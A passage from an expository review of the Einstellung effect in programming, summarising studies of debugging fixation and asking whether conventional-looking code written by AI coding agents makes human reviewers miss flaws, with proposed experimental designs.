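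Another program had altered versions that came closer to containing a planted error. It multiplied the numbers from 1 to 4 together and also added them up. The conventional version starts the product at 1 and the sum at 0. One altered version starts both at 1, which makes the sum too large by 1, and the other starts both at 0, which makes the product 0. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced programmers to assume the usual starting values and make more errors on the altered versions. They found no sign of this, and people scored worst on the conventional version.

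The arithmetic probably explains that result. Working out 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 takes some effort, while anything multiplied by 0 is 0. People also had to trace the program to give its exact output. A reviewer can approve a function without calculating anything, so reviewers might overlook starting values more easily than the people in this task did.

Misleading names caused many errors, but fewer among experienced programmers. One program sets a variable called `added` to 4 and passes it through functions called `add_1`, `twice`, `add_1` and `twice` again. Someone who trusts the names would answer 22, but `added` is still 4 at the end because the functions never return their results. About half the participants got this wrong. People with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22, presumably because they had learned to check what a function returns.

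Apart from Détienne's debugging study, these results come from people completing, recalling or tracing code. A direct test of whether familiar patterns hide errors would put the same error into a conventional program and an unconventional one that does the same job, and ask programmers of different experience to review them. If familiar patterns do hide errors, experienced reviewers should miss the error more often in the conventional program.

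The unconventional code in that experiment would be harder to understand, which should make its errors harder to find, but its oddness may also make people read more closely. These effects could cancel out, leaving equal scores even if familiar patterns had hidden some errors. Recording how long reviewers spend on the faulty line, and asking them afterwards what they thought it did, would help to tell the effects apart.

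## Fixation when programmers write and debug code

Programmers use familiar patterns to write code as well as to read it. In *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023) tested whether this produces the Einstellung effect. They worked at JetBrains Research, part of a company that makes programming tools. They first surveyed 129 Python developers online.

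The developers solved a short problem in four steps, then marked the Python functions they knew on a list. The researchers were looking for people who used a less efficient method despite knowing a better one. For example, this loop prints the position and value of each item in a list:

```
for i in range(len(letters)):
    print(i, letters[i])
```

The style guide that the researchers followed recommends Python's built-in `enumerate`, which supplies both at once:

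```
for i, letter in enumerate(letters):
    print(i, letter)
```

Of the 129 developers, 57 (44%) had at least one habit of this kind, and 16 of those had two or three. The 57 had used Python for 25 months on average, compared with 37 months for the other 72.

A week later, the researchers invited the 57 developers to an experiment, which 39 completed. The instructions asked for the most efficient code possible. Each developer solved four small problems, then four more that required the same logic but had different wording and data. Between the two sets, one group's code editor changed to an unfamiliar, high-contrast colour scheme. A second group got the same change and an instruction to forget the earlier problems and solutions, which had supposedly been a warm-up. The control group continued without the colour change or the instruction.

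Both interventions came from laboratory research on simpler puzzles. Tukhtieva had found that changing the background from a plain colour to bright photographs weakened the mental set of people solving water-jar problems on a screen. In other studies, people relied less on an earlier solution when experimenters told them to forget it.

Neither intervention helped the programmers. Only two of the 39 switched to a recommended method, and both were in the control group. Changes in solving time did not differ measurably between the groups, and developers rated the new colours 0.97 out of 5 for helpfulness. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that the change may have been too mild, since they had chosen one that a real code editor could use.

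This is weak evidence about whether familiar ideas make experts miss bugs. The researchers chose style habits because code with a style fault still runs and people can easily get used to writing it. The loop above prints the right answer, so using it is like using the long formula on a two-solution problem. No participant faced the equivalent of a one-solution problem, where the habit fails.

The researchers also relied on developers' existing habits instead of creating a mental set, so they could not compare people who had practised a method with people who had not, as Luchins did. Sergeyuk and colleagues think a likely reason for their result is that someone who marks `enumerate` on a list may know that it exists without considering it better. One participant also said the tasks were so simple that it was hard to use a different solution.

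Few of these developers were experts. Those with the habits had a year less experience on average. This could mean that experience protects people, or just that newer programmers haven't yet learned Python's conventions. Sergeyuk and colleagues say that less experienced programmers are more prone to "producing code with errors", but they counted style habits rather than errors.

### The debugging cycle

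A bug is a clear sign that the current solution is wrong, which programmers did not have in these exercises. Debugging means finding and fixing the bug's cause. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2026) reviews several models of debugging, most of which describe a cycle. In the model by Araki and colleagues, a programmer forms hypotheses about the cause, tests them, and revises them based on the results until the cause is clear.

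Fixation could disrupt this cycle. A familiar cause may come to mind first and keep the programmer from thinking of others. The programmer may then look only for evidence that supports it. When a test contradicts it, the programmer may adjust the idea slightly instead of dropping it.

Repeated failure is a sign of fixation only if developers don't learn from the attempts that fail. Starr and Storey cite a study of live-streamed programming in which developers edited and ran their code an average of seven times before fixing a defect.

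Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, used a bug that shows how this works. Her program prints a sales report. It should print the branch, salesperson and customer numbers only when they change, but part of the faulty report looks like this:

```
100   1225   32911   AUDIO INTERFACE
                     KEYBOARD
                     POWER SUPPLY
...
200   1321   10954   PRINTER MECHANISM
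200   1321   10954   THERMAL PRINTER
200   1321   10954   DIGITAL CLOCK
```

The first branch is correct, but from the second branch onward the numbers appear on every line. In simplified form, the correct version of the program prints each line as follows:

```
if branch_changed == "YES":
    copy the three numbers to the line
    branch_changed = "NO"
print the line
clear the line
```

Vessey removed the instruction that sets `branch_changed` back to "NO". After the first change of branch, the variable stays at "YES", so the program copies the numbers onto every later line.

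A programmer who reasons carefully might find the cause in three rounds:

1. The repeated numbers look like leftovers, so perhaps the program does not clear the line after printing it. But then the numbers would also repeat in the first branch, and they don't.
2. The program detects a new branch by comparing each record's branch number with the previous one. Perhaps it never updates the previous number. But then it would treat every record after the change as a new branch and print totals after each one, which it doesn't.
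3. The trouble starts at the first change of branch, which is when the program first sets `branch_changed` to "YES". If it never went back to "NO", the report would look exactly like this one.

A programmer could rule out both wrong ideas from the printed report, before looking at the code. But Vessey found that programmers generally looked for the instruction they believed was missing, without working out what else would happen if their idea were right.

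The programmers in her study stated 19 hypotheses about the bug. They blamed the clearing of the line in nine of them and the previous number in five. Only two hypotheses were correct, and both came from the same person. Four of the eight incorrect repairs added an instruction to clear all or part of the line, although the program already had one.

### How expert and novice debuggers change course

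Vessey's participants were 16 professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane. Half debugged the version above, and the other half debugged one with the same fault in the code that handled customer numbers. She recorded them thinking aloud as they worked.

Vessey's experts were less committed to their guesses about a problem than her novices were, so "they were not blind to new information". The experts made no more first guesses than the novices, and their first guesses were no better, although other studies had suggested that experts make good ones.

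Four of the 16 programmers settled on a hypothesis early and were so sure of it that they failed to understand the program or to check their repair. Three of them also missed signs that they might be wrong. Vessey classed all four as novices. Another four, two experts and two novices, stated a hypothesis but kept reading the program without using the hypothesis as a guide. Seven stated no hypothesis. The cycle therefore doesn't describe everyone, since some people find a fault just by coming to understand how the program works.

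The link between expertise and changing course is weaker than it looks, because Vessey used the same recordings to decide who was an expert. She counted how often each programmer switched between activities, re-examined the problem and moved to another part of the program, and classed those who did so least as experts. A programmer who makes a wrong repair has to start looking again, which tends to raise all three counts, so someone who clung to a bad idea was likely to be classed as a novice.

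The programmers' managers had also rated them, mainly by their years of programming work. These ratings agreed with Vessey's in only 10 of 16 cases. Five programmers made incorrect repairs, including all four of the committed programmers, and the managers had rated four of those five as novices. At least three of the four committed programmers were therefore novices by the managers' ratings too. But the managers had rated half of all the participants as novices, so three or more of the four would be novices by chance about 28% of the time.

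| How participants were classed | Experts' average time | Novices' average time |
|---|---|---|
| By Vessey, from the recordings | 15 min 40 s | 28 min 3 s |
| By their managers | 20 min 24 s | 23 min 19 s |

The fastest person had been a practising programmer for only two weeks. The study is reasonable evidence that people who treat their guesses as tentative debug better, but it does not show that they learn this from years of experience.

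### How often the first guess is wrong

*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) measured how hard it is to guess the cause of a bug. The researchers recruited 20 people from a graduate course in software engineering, many of whom also worked full time as developers. Each debugged three short web programs taken from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers post questions. The participants wrote down their hypotheses at three stages, so the researchers could see ideas that people would otherwise have tested and discarded.

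In a third of the 60 sessions, participants received no help. Their hypotheses in those sessions were as follows.

| Stage | What participants could use | Hypotheses so far | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 minutes) | The running program and a report of the fault | 27 | 3 |
| 2 (10 minutes) | The source code and documentation | 35 | 9 |
| 3 (20 minutes) | All of these, and the ability to edit and run the code | 38 | 15 |

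A wrong first guess was normal, at least when people had not seen the code. They also had few ideas, with a median of two per bug, even though they were encouraged to list as many as they could. Across all 60 sessions, the odds of fixing a bug were about five times higher for people who had a correct hypothesis by the second stage.

These figures do not show why people did not think of the right cause. They may have been stuck on their first idea, or they may not have known enough about the software to think of a better one.

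In the remaining sessions, the researchers offered help at the second stage. Some participants got two possible locations for the fault, and others got two possible causes with advice on how to test them. The first item in each pair was wrong and the second was right. Participants fixed the bug in 11 of 20 sessions without help, 13 of 20 with the locations and 16 of 20 with the causes.

In Alaboudi and LaToza's study, giving people possible causes of a bug raised their success rate from 55% to 80%. They report that people given these causes were six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is an odds ratio, adjusted for the task and the participants' knowledge and experience.

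Showing a wrong cause first did not prevent the improvement. This is evidence against a strong form of fixation, in which people can't get past the first idea they meet. The evidence is weak because the participants saw the right cause at almost the same moment and had not come up with the wrong one themselves.

### Fixation in ordinary work

In laboratory studies, programmers usually debug short pieces of code with bugs that someone else has chosen. For *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues watched ten developers at an American software start-up do their normal work for up to an hour each. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file or running a program, and judged whether a cognitive bias had influenced each one. They also noted which actions the developers later had to undo, redo or discard.

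The researchers linked 953 actions, nearly half of the total, to some bias. Developers reversed 80% of these actions, compared with 31% of the others. Fixation was the most common bias. It was linked to 477 actions, and developers reversed 428 (90%) of them.

One developer had a database query that kept returning nothing. He decided he had written it incorrectly and tried five different versions. None of them could have succeeded, because his programming environment had stopped working. He didn't notice that his editor was no longer colouring the code. When he finally noticed, he restarted the environment and had to try all five versions again. The researchers attribute 91 of his reversed actions, which took nearly 12 minutes, to his belief that the query was wrong.

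The 90% figure makes fixation look more harmful than the study can establish. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define fixation as holding to an initial assumption without adjusting enough to new or contrary evidence. An observer using that definition will mostly notice developers who persist with ideas that turn out to be wrong, and developers usually have to undo work based on wrong ideas. A developer who persists through several errors and proves to be right is much less likely to look fixated.

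The 2,084 actions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. They came from only ten people, and the developer with the broken environment accounts for about a fifth of the reversals that the researchers linked to fixation. The significance test treats the actions as independent, though one mistaken belief can produce dozens in a row. The study is better evidence that fixation happens in ordinary work than it is of how often fixation happens.

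Confirmation bias was less common in the count by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who grouped it with selective perception as "preconceptions". Developers reversed 69 of the 115 actions in this category. One developer wanted to check whether a new data structure contained a particular item. After an error, he rewrote the command eight times before concluding that the structure did not allow such checks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also cite research that links confirmation bias during testing to more defects, including defects that remain after release. This differs from misdiagnosing a fault, because a tester may never see a failure that needs explaining.

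The researchers later asked 16 developers, most of them from the same company, how often programmers act under each kind of bias. The developers rated memory bias, such as choosing whatever solution is easiest to recall, among the three most frequent kinds. They did not rate fixation among the top three, although it was the most common bias the researchers had observed. The chess experts who were told about the missed mate also underestimated how often it would happen, but the gap between the developers' ratings and the observations may partly reflect how the researchers defined and counted the biases.

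Starr and Storey interviewed 27 professional developers about debugging. Most had worked for more than ten years, and many relied on a feeling that a problem resembled one they had seen before. This often helped, but one developer described solving the wrong problem "because it looks a lot like ones you've seen before". Another, tired after several days on a problem, became certain that a piece of code did something it did not.

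In the first account, a programmer comes close to defining the Einstellung effect. But the programmer was recalling the search, and people who know how a search ended may remember their early ideas as more obviously wrong than they seemed at the time. The interviews show that experienced developers recognize the problem, but they cannot show how common it is or whether experience makes it worse.

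Other research on software developers concerns anchoring. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) describes a study in which developers estimated how long a project would take after reading a guess of two months from someone who admitted to knowing nothing about software projects. The guess strongly affected their estimates, despite warnings about it. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) concerns a similar effect of code descriptions on how understandable people judge the code to be.

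*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of 65 articles by Mohanani and colleagues, extends the idea from numbers to designs. When a customer asks for a change, developers may start from their initial understanding or first solution and adjust it too little. This is closer to the Einstellung effect, although the first solution need not be familiar. None of these findings shows that a first idea stops a programmer from finding the cause of a bug.

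### Fixation or missing knowledge?

A programmer may spend an hour pursuing the wrong cause of a bug because they don't know the right one, rather than because they are fixated. To show fixation, a study needs evidence that the programmer could have found the right cause if they hadn't thought of the wrong one first. Luchins used a control group to get this kind of evidence, and the chess researchers removed the familiar mate to see whether players could find the other one.

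By this standard, much of the evidence from debugging suggests that programmers lacked knowledge. In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, giving participants possible fault locations helped little, if at all. If they had failed mainly because a wrong idea kept them looking in the wrong place, showing them the faulty line should have helped more. One participant who received the location said it narrowed the search but was "still not sure how to fix the code". In six of the 20 failed sessions, the participant already had the correct hypothesis by the second stage, and their comments suggest they understood the fault but did not know how to repair it.

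Alaboudi and LaToza also describe a developer whose live-streamed program would not compile. He first blamed a standard input and output function, then spent about 20 minutes trying suggestions from Stack Overflow. Two viewers told him that he had not connected an external library correctly, and he soon found the solution. Because he gave up his first idea and tried several others, he seems to have lacked the right idea rather than fixated on the wrong one.

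The developer with the broken environment is a better example of fixation because he already knew how to restart it, and did so once he noticed the missing colours. Still, he might not have noticed them sooner even if he hadn't suspected the query. One of Starr and Storey's interviewees had a similar experience. He spent a Friday evening on a problem using one kind of validation check, and remembered the next morning that there was another, which he had ignored because it usually wasn't helpful.

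Vessey's results are harder to classify. Her participants probably had the knowledge they needed, because they were professional COBOL programmers, the program was simple, and the report contained enough information to reject the common wrong ideas. But no group debugged the program without the misleading symptom, so some participants might have struggled even without that symptom.

A small change to Alaboudi and LaToza's design would provide a better test. The experimenter could choose a bug whose real cause most participants know and suggest a familiar but wrong cause to only half of them. If the suggestion held people back, fewer in that half would fix the bug. Afterwards, the experimenter could tell everyone who had failed that the familiar cause was wrong and give them more time. Those who then found the real cause would have shown that they had the knowledge to do so.

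The experiment would need to be much larger than the existing ones. If 55% of people fixed the bug without a suggestion, as in Alaboudi and LaToza's unaided sessions, and the wrong suggestion lowered that to 35%, each group would need roughly 95 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

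## Whether conventional-looking agent code hides its flaws from reviewers

Someone debugging a program knows that something is wrong with it, but a code reviewer, who reads a change before it becomes part of the main program, usually has no such warning. On sites such as GitHub, programmers and coding agents submit changes as pull requests, which reviewers can approve, reject or comment on.

If the Einstellung effect occurs in review, conventional-looking agent code should hide flaws from people who know its patterns well. This hypothesis combines four claims:

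1. Agent code follows common patterns more closely than human code does.
2. Reviewers recognize the pattern and check the code less.
3. The flaw lies where the pattern does not fit the case.
4. As a result, reviewers miss more flaws.

No published experiment seems to test all four together. Many programmers believe something similar, though. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label opinions about code review in 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a theory from the labels by hand. One of its propositions is that clean, idiomatic AI code makes reviewers read less deeply and therefore catch less. They quote someone who complains that senior programmers approve code that "looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". They present the proposition as something to test and warn that their sources over-represent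 vocal early adopters and companies with products to promote.

### A retry that charges three times

Suppose an agent has to write a function that charges a customer's card through an outside payment service. Networks sometimes fail, so the agent wraps the charge in a standard retry:

```
def charge_customer(card, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(card, amount)
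        except TimeoutError:
            time.sleep(1)
    raise PaymentFailed()
```

The function tries to make the charge. If no reply arrives in time, it waits a second and tries again, up to three times in all. Experienced programmers have a programming plan for this and can recognize it from the loop and the `except` line. The plan works well for requests such as looking up today's exchange rate, because repeating them does no harm.

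A payment function that retries after a timeout can charge a customer more than once. A timeout only means that no reply came. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have taken the money and its reply may have been lost. If the service takes the money on all three attempts and every reply times out, a customer who owes $50 pays $150, and the function reports that the payment failed. One remedy, if the service supports it, is to create a unique key for the order before the loop starts and send it with every attempt, so that the service can recognize repeated requests and ignore them.

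No line of this function looks wrong. A reviewer cannot tell from the function whether it needs the key, because that depends on how the payment service treats repeated requests. An ordinary test might also miss the flaw. Programmers often test a retry with a stand-in for the real service that fails twice and then succeeds, and this function would pass. The test would expose the flaw only if the stand-in recorded a charge and then did not reply.

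### Is agent code more conventional?

In the largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected human-written functions in Python, Java and C from more than 34,000 GitHub projects. They gave each function's docstring, a short description of what it does, to three AI coding assistants and asked each for a new version. This produced 787,562 matched sets of human and AI code.

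The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones and had about half as many branches. The AI functions, which Improta and colleagues call "templated", also resembled one another in style and differed as a group from the human code.

Being alike is not quite the same as being conventional, since a group of functions could share a style that human readers find odd. A more direct measure is how well a language model can predict the code. The model goes through it one token at a time (a token is roughly a word or symbol) and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) defines the average surprise, *H*, over *N* tokens as

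*H* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it),

and the code's perplexity as e^*H*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. More predictable code has a lower perplexity.

Improta and colleagues found mixed results on this kind of measure. ChatGPT's Python was less predictable than human Python as written, but after the researchers normalized the names, all three assistants' code was more predictable than the human code. So the AI code seems to be more conventional in its structure than in its choice of names, and structure is what matters for the retry function.

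Two other papers suggest the same. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites research in which the perplexity of AI-written code varied less from token to token than that of human code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examines tens of thousands of programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, over six years that include the arrival of AI assistants. It concludes that AI has made the syntax of people's code more alike, but not necessarily what the code does.

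The comparison by Improta and colleagues probably exaggerates the difference between human code and the code of working agents. The assistants saw only a docstring, while the human functions came from real projects, where programmers add special cases over the years. A working agent can read the rest of the project and imitate it, but does not always do so. According to *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents' pull requests contain significantly more redundant code than human ones, because agents tend to write new code for jobs that the project's existing code already does. A redundant function may look conventional to programmers in general but strange to someone who knows the project.

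### Do reviewers check familiar-looking code less?

In a study by Park and colleagues, people spent less time looking at code that followed a rule against deep nesting, but whether the code was correct made no difference to how long they took to review it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. It fits the hypothesis that conventional-looking code hides its flaws, but it could also mean that simple code takes less time to understand, since a reviewer can read quickly and still check everything.

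Khojah and colleagues ran an eye-tracking experiment with 32 practitioners from 20 organizations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. Human programmers had written all the code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot existed, and the researchers then planted faults in it. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied the labels between participants, so that some people saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

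People looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they otherwise spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) to their time on a 25-line one. But their eye movements between pauses were about as long as without the label, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that people were equally thorough. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The label also highlighted the passage and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen people said they had used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with it.

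One of their passages, a five-line function that converted Celsius to Kelvin, comes close to the situation in the hypothesis. It followed the same pattern as the functions above it, but its description gave the wrong unit, Fahrenheit, and its code checked the same condition twice. The researchers had told participants that they would not assess their performance, and they did not count the faults anyone found, so we don't know how many people noticed these two.

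In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript solutions with or without explanatory comments, and measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments affected how much code programmers adopted, whatever their expertise. This is evidence that presentation influences programmers, including experts. However, well-commented code isn't necessarily conventional, and adopting code is not the same as missing a flaw in it.

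Experience reviewing agents' work may also matter. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, about 29 reviews each. As they gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period.

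These reviewers may have developed a mental set much as Luchins's students did, by seeing one sound solution after another. But they may also have learned correctly which changes were safe to approve, or taught their agents the project's rules. The study did not count the flaws they let through, so its results don't show whether they were justifiably confident or careless.

Programmers' survey answers go against the hypothesis. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 65% trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones at first, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human one. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI changes than human ones without further explanation,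 even after automated tests had passed. The difference was largest for refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does. For these, 146 people rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The survey found no evidence that experience with code review affected this caution. However, the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the true difference is probably smaller.

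Actual review practice looks less cautious than the survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues also analysed pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects. In projects that merged some changes without review, 41% of the agents' refactors and 69% of their changes to tests had no human review. For human pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The survey respondents and these projects are different populations, so this does not show that anyone misreported their habits, but people's claims to be cautious are poor evidence that they read code carefully.

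### Where the flaws in AI code lie

The retry function is dangerous because its pattern is generally right but wrong for payments. If most flaws in AI code were of another kind, such as misspelled names or calls to functions that don't exist, a reviewer's familiarity with the pattern would do little to hide them.

Researchers have classified these flaws in several ways, but none of the sources here measures how often a familiar pattern fails to fit. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) summarizes two studies with different conclusions. Fan and colleagues found that an early OpenAI model made many of the same mistakes as human programmers, and also produced misleading names and irrelevant helper functions. Tambon and colleagues described ten bug patterns that differ from those in human code. A bug that people don't usually make might be harder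 to spot because reviewers have never learned to look for it, which would be a lack of knowledge rather than fixation.

Improta and colleagues found that simple, repetitive faults, such as parameters that a function accepts and never uses, were more common in AI code. An unused parameter might mean that the assistant wrote the standard version of a function and ignored the detail that made this case special, or it might be harmless. The researchers found these faults with programs that scan code for known warning signs. Such a program would probably not flag the retry function unless someone had specified which calls are unsafe to repeat.

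They also tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The scanning programs reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. The researchers had chosen tasks that tended to produce such problems, so these figures do not represent ordinary work, but they do suggest that newer models still produce flawed code.

The claim that flaws lie where a pattern does not fit is therefore plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by collecting bugs from agent-written code that reviewers had approved, and asking independent programmers whether each faulty passage would have been correct in a more typical setting.

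### Do reviewers miss more flaws?

The extensive data on pull requests cannot show whether conventional-looking agent code hides its flaws from reviewers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) observes that existing studies describe the outcomes of agents' pull requests but do not measure what reviewers point to. The studies it summarizes found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster. In May 2025, the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents' changes and 5 hours for human ones. By early 2026, the medians had risen to between 2 and 3 hours for agents' changes and about 8 hours for human ones.

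A fast merge may mean that the reviewer was careless, or that the change was small and obviously correct. Longer discussions are also ambiguous. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews of AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds of comments than reviews of human-written code. But in two thirds of these conversations an AI agent replied to the human, so the extra rounds don't necessarily mean that people read more closely.

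The most relevant experiment is in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026). The 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to the code, which was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. The code was either simple or complex, and the revision was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

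If AI functions are shorter and have fewer branches, the result suggests that reviewers should be better at catching errors in them, which fits poorly with the hypothesis. However, the experiment did not vary how familiar the code looked, and even a long, complex function can consist entirely of familiar parts. Familiar patterns could therefore still hide flaws, while simplicity may make errors easier to catch. Even if the Einstellung effect occurs, reviewers may not miss more flaws overall in AI code.

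### Trust, volume and code that nobody wrote

If reviewers do miss more flaws in agent code, the reasons may be unrelated to how familiar the code looks.

The experiments with labels give little support to the possibility that reviewers trust the machine too much. Besides the result from Singh and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues summarize two earlier studies. In the first, from 2020, a group of 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written, though the machine was a repair tool that predated today's language models. In the second, Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 participants that the code they were checking and repairing came from a language model. Those participants checked more in some respects and performed better. So a label tends to make people more careful or has no clear effect.

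Even without a label, people can overtrust a machine or something it produces. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that when agent code was hard to review, some treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct. A passing test would reassure these developers about the retry function for the wrong reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing labels when nearly every change carries one. An hour-long experiment would not reveal this effect.

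The volume of code is probably a bigger problem than any effect of its style. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by agents and found that 84% had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. Some people may have read a change without leaving a comment. Even so, many of these flaws will have got through because nobody looked, and a person who never reads the retry function cannot fixate on its pattern. Reviewers who do read it may skim because they have twenty more changes waiting. If so, they should miss flaws in unconventional code too.

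The remaining explanation is that people understand code less well if they did not write it. This cannot fully explain the difficulty, because reviewers rarely write the code they review, whether it comes from a person or an agent. With an agent's code, however, there may be no human author to ask. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 15% for a human-authored one. Agarwal and colleagues found that the submitter was the only human in the discussion for 40% of agents' pull requests, compared with 22% of human ones. If a person had written the retry function, they might have mentioned that the payment service ignores repeated requests, or realized when asked that it does not.

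### Would an oddity stand out?

Conventional-looking code might instead make flaws easier to notice, if flaws tend to look unusual, much as a spelling mistake is easier to see in a plain sentence than in a page of unfamiliar names. There is some evidence that bugs do tend to be unusual. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) cites a 2016 study in which Ray and colleagues found that code containing bugs was less predictable to language models than other code.

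But a person may not notice code that a language model would assign a low probability. Détienne's experts had trouble finding wrong values where they expected right ones, though those values would have been statistically unusual.

The result from Ray and colleagues also describes buggy code on average, and the retry function is an exception because it contains no odd line. If anything, the corrected version is less predictable, since it has an extra key that most retries do not need. An experienced reviewer who scans for anything unusual might question the key but pass the version that lacks it.

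The two predictions may therefore apply to different flaws. Conventional code could make a wrong symbol easier to see, at least for someone reading closely, but make it harder to see that the whole pattern is in the wrong place. An experiment that used only wrong symbols could show that familiar patterns help reviewers, but that result wouldn't apply to the retry.

### A blunder or an adequate move?

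Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts rejected familiar blunders, but about half of them chose a familiar move that was only adequate. A function that can charge people three times is clearly a blunder, judged by its consequences. If reviewers treat it as one, they should reject it and the hypothesis should fail.

The refutation of each chess blunder was visible on the board, and some bugs are just as visible in the code. If a function calculates an average by dividing by the length of a list, a reviewer who thinks about an empty list will see that it divides by zero. Every line of the retry function does what it appears to do, but the function has a flaw that depends on the payment service. It will look like the adequate chess move until a reviewer asks what has already happened by the time the timeout occurs, which is the only way to find the flaw.

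This suggests that familiar patterns are most likely to hide flaws that depend on something outside the code. Agents can run their code and fix crashes before submitting it, so a larger share of the flaws left for reviewers may be of this kind. One developer in the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues similarly worried that AI code could pass the tests and "still be logically wrong". Neither the chess results nor the reviewing experiments establish this, but the possibility affects which flaw an experimenter should plant.

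### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment needs two versions of a function with the same flaw. For the retry, the conventional version could be the one above. The unconventional version could call itself with one fewer attempt remaining instead of using a loop. Both versions would behave identically, charging the customer three times in the same circumstances. The researchers would write several such pairs with different flaws, so that the result did not depend on the payment example.

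Each reviewer would see one version, randomly labeled as the work of a coding agent or a human colleague. Half the reviewers would have long professional experience and half would have little. The researchers would also ask reviewers whether they had dealt with repeated charges before, since that may matter more than years in the job. Everyone would have plenty of time and only three changes to review, so that volume would not affect the comparison. Two of the changes would be sound, to show whether some reviewers object to everything.

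The competing explanations predict different results.

| If the main influence is | Conventional or unconventional code | AI or human label |
|---|---|---|
| The Einstellung effect | More misses in conventional code, mainly among experienced reviewers who have not met the flaw before | No difference |
| Trust in the machine | No difference | More misses with the AI label |
| Suspicion of the machine | No difference | Fewer misses with the AI label |
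| Ease of reading | Fewer misses in conventional code | No difference |

More than one of these influences could operate at once, which is why the experiment should vary the code and the label independently.

The study also needs a control like the one-solution problem in chess, to show that reviewers can recognize the flaw. A separate group would receive the same functions with a direct question, such as what happens if the service takes the money but its reply never arrives. If nearly everyone in this group sees the repeated charge in both versions, a lack of knowledge does not explain why other reviewers miss it without the question. If people answer correctly less often for the unconventional version, that version is harder to understand, and the researchers would have to rewrite it until the two were equally clear.

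If reviewers miss the flaw 50% of the time in unconventional code and 65% of the time in conventional code, an experiment with one flawed function per person would need about 170 reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment the size of the one by Singh and colleagues would be large enough. If the 15-point difference exists only among experienced reviewers, detecting that effect of experience would take about 340 people in each of the four combinations of code and experience, or nearly 1,400 in all, not counting the control group.

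## Whether an agent's plan or first suggestion blocks better alternatives

Many coding agents show the user a plan before they change any code, and the user can approve, edit or reject it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) distinguishes approving a plan from reviewing finished code. A code reviewer mostly looks for flaws, while someone approving a plan also has to judge whether the AI has chosen a suitable approach. The plan gives little help with that judgement because it usually lists only the steps of the chosen approach.

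Approving a plan therefore resembles a two-solution problem. A workable answer is already on the table, and nothing signals that a better one exists.

A reviewer gets the idea from the agent, while the chess players recalled the smothered mate from memory. This difference could weaken the effect, since people may be more suspicious of someone else's idea than of their own. It could also strengthen it, since the plan can suggest a method that would never have occurred to the reviewer. In earlier experiments, seeing misleading answers beforehand hindered Wiley's participants who knew little about baseball, but Alaboudi and LaToza's programmers fixed more bugs after reading a wrong cause and then the right one. Wiley's experiment is the closer comparison because a person approving a plan usually sees only one idea.

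### A cache for a slow page

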